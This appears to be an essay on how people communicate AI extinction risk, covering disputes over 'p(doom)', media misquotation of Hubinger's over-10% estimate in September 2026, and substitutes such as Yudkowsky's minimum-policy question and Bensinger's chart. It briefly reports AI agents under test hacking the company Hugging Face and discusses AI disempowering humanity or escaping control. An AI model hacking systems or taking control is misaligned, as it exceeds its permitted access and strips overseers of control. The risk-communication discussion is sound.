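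He points out that campaigners convinced the world of the dangers of climate change, nuclear war and asteroids while mostly keeping specific probabilities to academic settings. He suggests getting people used to probabilities by using them for harmless subjects first, such as a 60% chance of going to a party. To a general audience, he would say something like "We're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology."

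One commenter replied that people debate on Twitter to convince onlookers, who can quietly change their minds without losing status. King agreed, but thought onlookers would also dismiss language that sounded like unearned confidence. The commenter expected "It's risky" to provoke the answer that all technologies are risky and we are still alive, and saw no way to answer that argument without probabilities. King said the opponent would then at least have raised the subject first. A speaker could also explain why AI differs from earlier technologies, which might be more convincing than a percentage.

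King also faced the objection that believing AI may kill everyone is a far stronger shibboleth than the term "P(doom)", and a much easier target. He thought people focused more on short phrases than on ideas. He gave himself as an example, saying that he rejects the label "effective altruist" because of the movement's association with atheism, but very much wants to slow down AGI.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader used an example from the movement's history to defend the use of numbers. Many people had dismissed longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority, as mathematical blackmail because it seemed to let a tiny probability justify unlimited spending. The argument became much more persuasive when its supporters stressed that the probability was not tiny. King replied that "bad things are likely" would reach an average person better than "bad things are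 50% likely".

Someone who puts the probability of doom at 50% or above can honestly call it likely, but someone at 10% can't. If she says only that doom is possible, she sounds like the people whom critics of longtermism accused of blackmail, so she needs some way to express one in ten. A LessWrong commenter tells ordinary people that the risk is more than 1%, and adds that a passenger plane with a 1% chance of crashing would not take off. The comparison explains the number to people who have never studied probability.

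### Hubinger's 10%

A much larger audience heard such a number in September 2026. On September 8, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. He accused the companies of "gambling with our lives", which is almost the wording King had recommended. He also said that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

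Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was not clearly on track to do so. Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'* also quotes his follow-up, in which he said the risk from present models is low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

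News reports soon changed parts of this estimate. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger correctly but then described his figure as the chance that AI will destroy humanity by 2030. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* had the right deadline in the article, but its summary gave the deadline as "this decade" and attributed the estimate to several researchers. Both may have combined Hubinger's probability with Coxon's deadline. If the risk were constant, a 10% chance over ten years would mean about a 4% chance by the end of 2030, so reporting 10% by that date more than doubles the estimated risk.

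L'Express may have made the opposite mistake when it attributed a 10% estimate to Coxon. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes passages of his post, but none of them contains a percentage. He may have given one in an interview, or L'Express may have mistakenly attributed Hubinger's estimate to him.

The headline of Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, dropped "more than" from Hubinger's estimate, and the article's summary said the 10% applied "without proper safeguards". Hubinger did not state that condition. If his figure already allows for the safeguards he expects people to adopt, it is much worse news than a 10% risk with no safeguards.

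Hubinger's own wording was also loose. He wrote that AI "could kill all humans" and then that "it" was above 10%, which might mean the chance that AI becomes able to kill everyone or the chance that it does. He almost certainly meant the second, but CBS News kept the ambiguity in its headline, which gave a more than 10% chance that AI "could" do it. The Financial Express was more careful than most, telling readers that the estimate was Hubinger's own and not Anthropic's, that it concerned future systems, and that no hard data supported it.

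Many people were more interested in why he had said it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that the post was widely seen as either a disastrous gaffe or deliberate fear marketing, weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. IBTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quoted the computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations, as saying that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing". Coxon had already denied this, saying that executives and senior researchers often tone down their fears for the press. Samuel Marks, who also leads a research team at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees are generally more worried.

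Marketing is a poor explanation for Hubinger's post, because a company preparing to sell shares would hardly want a senior employee to say that it has no plan for controlling its future product. If Coxon is right about executives, some public estimates may also be lower than private ones, while the group loyalty that King describes would push estimates up among colleagues. The same person might then have reasons to give a journalist a lower number than they would give a fellow researcher.

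### What listeners infer from a percentage

Axios says AI researchers speak a "probabilistic dialect", in which 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Other people heard a safety warning, as they would if Boeing's head of safety told them before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

*Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026) argues that most non-technical people assume a figure from Anthropic's head of alignment science is an expert estimate. But nobody has seen AI cause an extinction, and no field has a record of predicting one. Narayanan and Kapoor hope policymakers will recognise that such numbers don't come from a validated method.

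*Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* (Valentine, 2026) makes a similar argument from inside the culture that uses such numbers. When critics accuse a researcher of pretending to have a scientific model, defenders often answer that a probability only reports what someone believes. Valentine thinks this ignores how the public usually encounters probabilities. Rain forecasts, surgical risks and polls come from established procedures, so listeners assume that an expert's number does too. If your financial adviser said your portfolio had a 0.05% chance of going bust, and later admitted to guessing, you would be angry even if the guess had been sincere.

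This seems right about the 10%, but it doesn't follow that listeners should ignore it. Hubinger didn't calculate the figure, but he does know more than they do about how hard superintelligence is to align. He draws on that knowledge much more directly when he says that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence, and a reader can understand that statement without knowing how he uses percentages.

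Valentine suggests four ways to avoid misleading people and says what is wrong with each. A researcher can explain that there are no good models before giving a number, but people will usually quote the number alone. She can say "a small but serious chance", which leaves out the estimate. She can quote a survey of researchers, but then she isn't giving her own view. Or she can decline to give a number and say that the risk is far too high, which conveys very little. A median from hundreds of researchers also sounds even more like the product of an established procedure, although the individual answers may be guesses.

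When Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee that week, he wrote, as Axios reports, that if people build superintelligence before alignment is more robust, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it." He said most people could die if that happened. He gave no percentage, but "I expect" implies that he thinks losing control is more likely than not if superintelligence is built before alignment is more robust.

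A politician can see from Christiano's statement, and not from Hubinger's 10%, what has to change: nobody should build superintelligence until alignment is more robust. But Christiano didn't say how likely companies are to build it anyway or how soon, so someone who thinks superintelligence is a century away could agree with him and do nothing. Someone who accepts Hubinger's figure can't respond that way, because it puts a substantial risk within ten years.

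### Why this warning spread

An explicit probability of extinction made headlines widely and the public paid attention, which may count against King. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, called the term "suddenly mainstream". But Coxon's post came first and drew far more views. Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate* put its views at over 170 million the following week, while the BBC had counted more than 10 million for Hubinger's when IBTimes reported on it, though the two counts come from different days. If the quoted passages are representative, Coxon's message was closer to King's advice than to p(doom). However, Axios says the warning became "vastly more explosive" once Hubinger supported it.

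Earlier events suggest that neither a resignation nor a number was enough. William Saunders told a US Senate committee in 2024 that he had left OpenAI because he no longer trusted it to make responsible decisions about AGI, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that the world was in peril. Neither resignation caused anything similar, nor did Amodei's 25% estimate in 2025. His figure was higher than Hubinger's, but he was talking about things going "really, really badly", not specifically about everyone dying.

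Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, attributes the difference to circumstances. For years, warnings about AI had drawn little public reaction. By September the public was more receptive, partly because AI agents that OpenAI was testing had hacked the company Hugging Face in July and AI had produced striking results in mathematics. Lambert adds that fear attracts attention, and that the public heard some of the most extreme views of the risk.

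People who had been warning about extinction for years were surprised too. *America's great AI freakout has begun*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, quotes Soares as saying that the message "never broke containment until now". It describes parents at a hockey match asking a congressman what was going on, and a counsellor in Detroit who sent Coxon's CNN interview to her friends. Some agreed with her, and others thought of her as "the weird friend". She had sent an interview, so this small example fits the objection to King that the belief marks people out whatever term they use for it.

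So many things happened at once that nobody can say how much the percentage contributed. View counts also measure attention rather than persuasion, and they include people who thought Anthropic was advertising. Hubinger defined the event and stated a deadline, but the estimate was still misquoted, so doing both doesn't guarantee accurate quotation. One case can't show how often this happens, or whether a conditional statement like Christiano's would have fared better with the same audience.

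An experiment could help with the last question. Researchers could randomly assign people to read Hubinger's original post, the same post with "a serious chance" in place of the number, or Christiano's sentence under Hubinger's name. They could then ask readers what Hubinger had claimed, how much they trusted him, how likely they thought extinction was and which policies they supported. A week later, they could ask what the readers remembered.

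## Asking for something other than a probability

Yudkowsky would like people to exchange statements that show what would have to change, as Christiano's warning about superintelligence does. In a 2008 essay, he advised against turning non-numerical reasoning into what looks like a numerical probability. In his thread on X, he suggested replacing p(doom) with the question "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?"

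One commenter on *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* assumed that AGI is reachable, that superintelligence would soon follow, and that nobody can robustly align a superintelligence even in principle. The commenter then gave two answers, depending on how hard AGI is to build.

If AGI needs training runs far larger than today's biggest, the minimum policy is a permanent worldwide halt. China and the United States would enforce it through a joint military treaty, like nuclear non-proliferation but with less tolerance for rogue states. If AGI needs only a training run costing less than $50 million, and the key ideas fit into a few papers, there may be no policy that works.

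Someone who doubted that governments would ever agree to a halt could put p(doom) at 95% in both cases, but diplomats clearly have something to attempt only in the first. The two answers also show what the commenter thinks the danger depends on. Governments can find and close enormous data centres, but they would struggle to stop every group with $50 million.

Another commenter gave a p(doom) of anywhere from almost 0 to almost 100%, because they were counting branches of a quantum multiverse. That range is too wide to be useful. But the same person was willing to limit everyone, themselves included, to computers with about 512 kilobytes of memory, as part of a wider programme to prevent accidental AGI. A phone with 8 gigabytes has about 16,000 times as much, so this answer clearly shows how seriously they take the danger.

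The post is favorable toward Yudkowsky's question but describes it as more opinionated than p(doom) and noticeably harder to answer, since most people probably already have an implicit probability. It allows "nothing" as an answer, but that answer could come from someone who thinks AI is safe without any new policy or from someone who thinks no policy could save humanity.

### Whose policy, and why only one

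The LessWrong user 1a3orn has long disliked p(doom), but thinks Yudkowsky's question would also be a bad centrepiece for discussion. One objection is that the question doesn't specify whose policy it means. It could be a United Nations treaty, American regulation, something a charitable funder does, or a plan magically placed in the heads of the top 20 people at each of the top 20 AI companies. The answer depends on which is meant, because a limit on training runs might be sufficient if every country adopted it but useless if only one did.

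The commenter who proposed a halt was replying to this objection and said who would enforce it. Someone then pointed out that the reply answered Yudkowsky's question without defending the question's wording, and the commenter agreed. Someone careful can always name the government, just as they can define doom. But people are probably more likely to name the government, because a ban obviously needs someone to enforce it.

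1a3orn also asked why there should be a single policy, when several measures that are inadequate alone might be enough together. Asking for one policy might draw attention to dramatic actions, as talk of a "pivotal act" (one decisive step that removes the danger for good) arguably does. Another reader replied that if X and Y are policies, "X and Y" is also a policy. That answers the logical objection, but people asked for one policy may still think of something dramatic first.

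The word "necessary" is a bigger problem. Suppose exactly two packages would prevent extinction. One combines a limit on training runs with international inspections, and the other is a ban on making advanced AI chips. Each is sufficient, but neither is necessary, because the other would also work. The only necessary and sufficient policy is "the limit with inspections, or the chip ban", which is a list of everything that works.

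A reader who noticed this problem suggested asking for a *minimal sufficient* policy, meaning one that works but would fail if any part were missing. Both packages qualify, so a respondent can name either. This wording is clearly better, but it makes answers harder to compare, because two people who name different packages may agree about everything.

### How much risk may remain

Another commenter couldn't tell what Yudkowsky meant by "prevent", since every policy leaves some probability of extinction. Yudkowsky might want a policy that reduces the risk to 50%, 10%, 1% or zero.

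Suppose a respondent puts the risk at 60% with no new policy, 40% if governments license AI developers, 8% under a treaty limiting training runs, and 0.5% under a permanent halt. Her minimum policy is licensing if the risk may be as high as 50%, the treaty if it may be 10%, and the halt if it may be 1%. If it has to be zero, she has no answer. In the notation used earlier, she is looking for the least demanding policy *a* such that

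P(D | a) ≤ t,

and nobody has told her the threshold t. She therefore still needs policy-conditional estimates, at least rough ones, and two people with the same estimates may name different policies because they assume different thresholds.

Readers who knew Yudkowsky's work well disagreed about his threshold. One guessed that he wanted the risk from AI to be no higher than the background risk of nuclear war. Another remembered him saying he would take any solution that left at most a 50% chance of doom, but couldn't find where he said it. The first reader admitted that this recollection was a reason to doubt their own guess.

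One person found the objection unhelpfully intellectual. If someone asks what it would take to fix a door, and you say the broken hinge needs replacing, it is tiresome to hear that a new hinge has only a certain probability of fixing it. The person asking wants to learn what is broken, and talking about probabilities often just adds work.

Someone else replied that fixing doors is vastly easier than predicting the future. They asked readers to imagine having to name, in 1875, 1920, 1945 or 2025, the minimum policy that would prevent Germany from invading France within 50 years. They preferred to ask which policies best support peace between the two countries, and how.

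Which comparison is better depends on what a person believes about AI. The commenter who wanted a halt thinks that either someone builds AGI or nobody does, and calls the policy "essentially binary". For that person, the danger is fairly like a broken hinge. Someone who expects decades of new AI systems, each with its own risks, is in a position closer to that of a French diplomat in 1920.

The same critic saw no virtue in doing the minimum to prevent extinction. That is fair as advice to governments, but the question needs the word "minimum" because without it everyone could give the same uninformative answer, "ban all computers".

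The person who defended the door comparison also suggested asking what policy, adopted by a government or by treaty, would mean that preventing extinction from AGI was no longer at or near the top of civilisation's priorities. Respondents can answer this without choosing a percentage, but their answers depend on what else they are worried about. Someone who becomes convinced that a terrible pandemic is coming may stop ranking AI first even if no policy has been adopted.

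A further objection draws on dath ilan, a fictional world invented by Yudkowsky. One reader understood dath ilan to be responding adequately to AI while still spending a significant share of its resources on AI safety, which would mean that a policy can be good enough even though AI remains a top priority. The reader proposed asking instead when *improving AI policy* would stop being a wise government's first priority. Another suggestion was to ask which AI policy would most reduce existential risks overall, including risks unrelated to AI. People who think AI is fairly safe and fear other disasters more might then answer that governments should do nothing, or even speed AI up.

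### What a policy doesn't explain

1a3orn's most serious objection, which seems right, is that a policy, like a p(doom), follows from a person's model of AI but doesn't reveal that model. The call for a permanent halt is easy to interpret only because the commenter listed three assumptions first. Without them, the call might have come from someone who thinks alignment is possible but doesn't trust companies to attempt it, and who could accept a temporary halt.

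One commenter expects that conversations about AI would go better if people asked each other which policies they prefer. He had been in an argument about the value of free speech that was getting nowhere, but when he described the mechanisms he would like to see on social media, he and the other person quickly agreed on what to do.

The story supports 1a3orn's view as much as his own. 1a3orn thought the question might help people form coalitions, which MIRI seems to want, but would not help them understand how AI will develop. The two men agreed about social media without settling what free speech is worth. Members of a coalition may not need to settle such questions, but researchers trying to work out whether alignment is possible do need to.

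### Bensinger's chart

A more direct way to learn someone's model is to ask about its parts. Bensinger (2023), in *AI Views Snapshots*, complained that arguments on Twitter were mostly about which tribe a person belonged to. He wanted more concrete claims and probabilities, and posted a chart of statements for people to rate. The chart goes well beyond separate estimates for each outcome. It uses the term STEM+ AI for AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, and its statements include:

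- STEM+ AI will exist by 2035, and by 2100.
- Within ten years of STEM+ AI, AIs will be *able* to disempower humanity, and, separately, they *will* disempower it.
- The first AI to reach this level will disempower humanity within three months.
- Researchers will solve enough of the alignment problem.
- Governments will generally be reasonable in how they handle AI risk.
- Technical research is more useful than policy work for preventing AI catastrophes.
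- If AI wiped out humanity and colonised the universe, the future would go about as well as if humanity had survived, or better.
- It would be an unprecedentedly huge tragedy if nobody ever built STEM+ AI.

Respondents mark the probabilities they would give each statement, and can also mark those they think a reasonable and informed person might give. One respondent put the chance that AIs will disempower humanity within ten years of STEM+ AI below 1%. They were confident that 10% was wrong but could imagine a reasonable person believing it, though not a much higher figure. A single p(doom) figure doesn't show which other estimates a respondent disagrees with but still considers reasonable.

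Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, filled in a version in words. Tang expected AIs to become able to disempower humanity but not to do it, researchers to find good enough ways to keep AI aligned, and governments to be generally reasonable. A reader immediately saw that they disagreed most about the last two and asked about them. Tang replied that conversations with policymakers, AI companies and journalists showed increasing coordination. The reader agreed that such people were becoming aware of the risk, but didn't expect this to happen soon enough to keep it below, say, 10%. If the two had exchanged p(doom)s, they would have needed several more questions to find this disagreement.

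Tang also answered that STEM+ AI would exist by 2035 but not by 2100, which one reader took for a contradiction. Tang meant that human scientists would improve so much, partly with the help of AI, that AI would no longer be better than the best of them. People who wrote "by 2100" probably didn't have that in mind.

Other statements were ambiguous too. One reader asked whether AIs would count as disempowering humanity if they took over and created a decent utopia. Another tested the statement about AI colonising the universe with an example. Suppose a future without humans has a 1% chance of being great and a 99% chance of being mediocre, while a future with humans has a 40% chance of being great and a 60% chance of being mediocre. Picking one future of each kind at random, the chance that the AI future is at least as good is

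0.01 + 0.99 × 0.60 ≈ 60%.

But on average the AI future is clearly worse, so someone who compared averages would answer close to zero.

The chart doesn't show people's reasons, either. Bensinger's answers implied that he thought technical research was about 90% likely to be less useful than policy work. A reader found this worrying from someone at an organisation known for technical research, and asked whether he thought time was too short or the research wouldn't succeed. In written comments beside the answers, the respondent who put disempowerment below 1% feared instead that companies might gain controllable AI so capable that most people became worthless to them, leaving the owners with no incentive to keep everyone else alive.

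*Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* considers the chart too complex for gauging opinion, except in a one-time, fairly high-effort survey. That is probably true for a large group asked every few months, since busy people would stop answering. The complexity matters less for two people who already plan to spend an hour arguing. Readers made a web version and a spreadsheet for comparing recorded answers. Bensinger put his own answers behind a link so that others could fill in theirs without being influenced, which makes them less likely to count the same evidence repeatedly.

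### Evidence, worry and plain words

Some people want a question that fits into conversation. One commenter proposed: "Don't tell me what it is. What would change your p(doom)?"

One can similarly ask what has already changed someone's estimate. A LessWrong critic of the term imagines Gloomer, a temperamental pessimist who starts with extinction odds of 99:1. He then learns of a promising alignment technique that solves part of the problem, and his odds fall to 9:1. His p(doom) is now 90%, which sounds like bad news, but if you ask how he has changed his mind, he tells you about a technique that cut his odds of extinction by a factor of eleven.

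Suppose his listener starts at 50%. If she averages her figure with his, she moves to 70%. If she instead accepts his judgement of the technique and hadn't heard of it before, her odds fall from 1:1 to 1:11, or a probability of about 8%. The critic says that conversations become productive sooner when they are about reasons rather than conclusions.

Gloomer's account avoids the complaint that "I'm worried about AI risk" is at least as vague as a number, because his listener can read about the technique and check whether he has understood it. But the account doesn't reveal his overall estimate, since someone who had moved from 11% to about 1% could tell exactly the same story. The commenter's version also requires people to predict what would change their minds, as choosing observable indicators did.

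The complaint applies much more strongly to asking people how worried they are, which the critic suggested when a reader asked for a short replacement for p(doom). Worry depends on how likely someone thinks the disaster is, how bad it would be, and how anxious they are in general. A new parent who puts the risk at 2% may be more worried than a researcher who has held an estimate of 30% for fifteen years. Asking why they are worried helps a good deal, because the parent might say that even 2% is intolerable, but then most of the information comes from the reasons they give.

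Another commenter would ask whether a person expects everyone to be dead within a few decades because of AI. This allows answers such as "probably not", "it depends on whether governments act" or "I don't think we'll literally die, but". The question is more precise than "What's your p(doom)?" because it specifies the event, the cause and a rough deadline, but the answers are less precise. Someone at 30% and someone at 0.1% can both honestly say "probably not", although one may think the risk justifies a halt and the other may think it can be ignored. The commenter doesn't object to people adding a number, and it would be worth asking for one when the answer is "probably not".

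### Comparing the substitutes

A long conversation is the slowest option. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) drew on 17 semi-structured interviews with AI safety experts because many of the field's opinions exist only in people's heads and lunchtime conversations. The times below are rough guesses, since nobody seems to have measured them.

| Question | What an answer reveals | Time to answer | Can people's answers be compared? |
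|---|---|---|---|
| P(doom) | Overall risk of an event that is often undefined | Seconds | They look comparable but often aren't |
| Minimum policy | What the danger depends on, and what the person would give up to avoid it | Several minutes | Only with the same threshold and the same governments in mind |
| Bensinger's chart | Separate views on timing, AI's abilities, alignment and governments | Up to half an hour | Yes, where people read the statements alike |
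| What would change your estimate? | Evidence and reasoning | A few minutes | Hardly |
| How worried are you, and why? | Strength of feeling and the main reason for it | A minute | No |
| Do you expect everyone to die because of AI? | Whether the person thinks it likely, and sometimes what it depends on | Seconds | Roughly, but "probably not" covers a huge range |
| Long interview | Most of the person's reasoning | An hour or more | Only after someone sorts the answers into categories |

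Yudkowsky's question is 14 words long. Commenters who wanted something punchier suggested "What's your min(pol)?" and "What's your mintervention?". Either might catch on, but with a shorter name people would more easily forget to specify whose policy it is and how much risk may remain.

Dahlgren, in *The spectrum of views on AI safety*, looks for something between p(doom), which is too simple, and expert survey questions, which are too complicated. A small set of well-chosen estimates could place people along a few axes, as in a political spectrum. Choosing the right estimates is difficult, but a researcher could begin with a large collection of completed charts like Bensinger's and look for the four or five statements whose answers best predict the rest.
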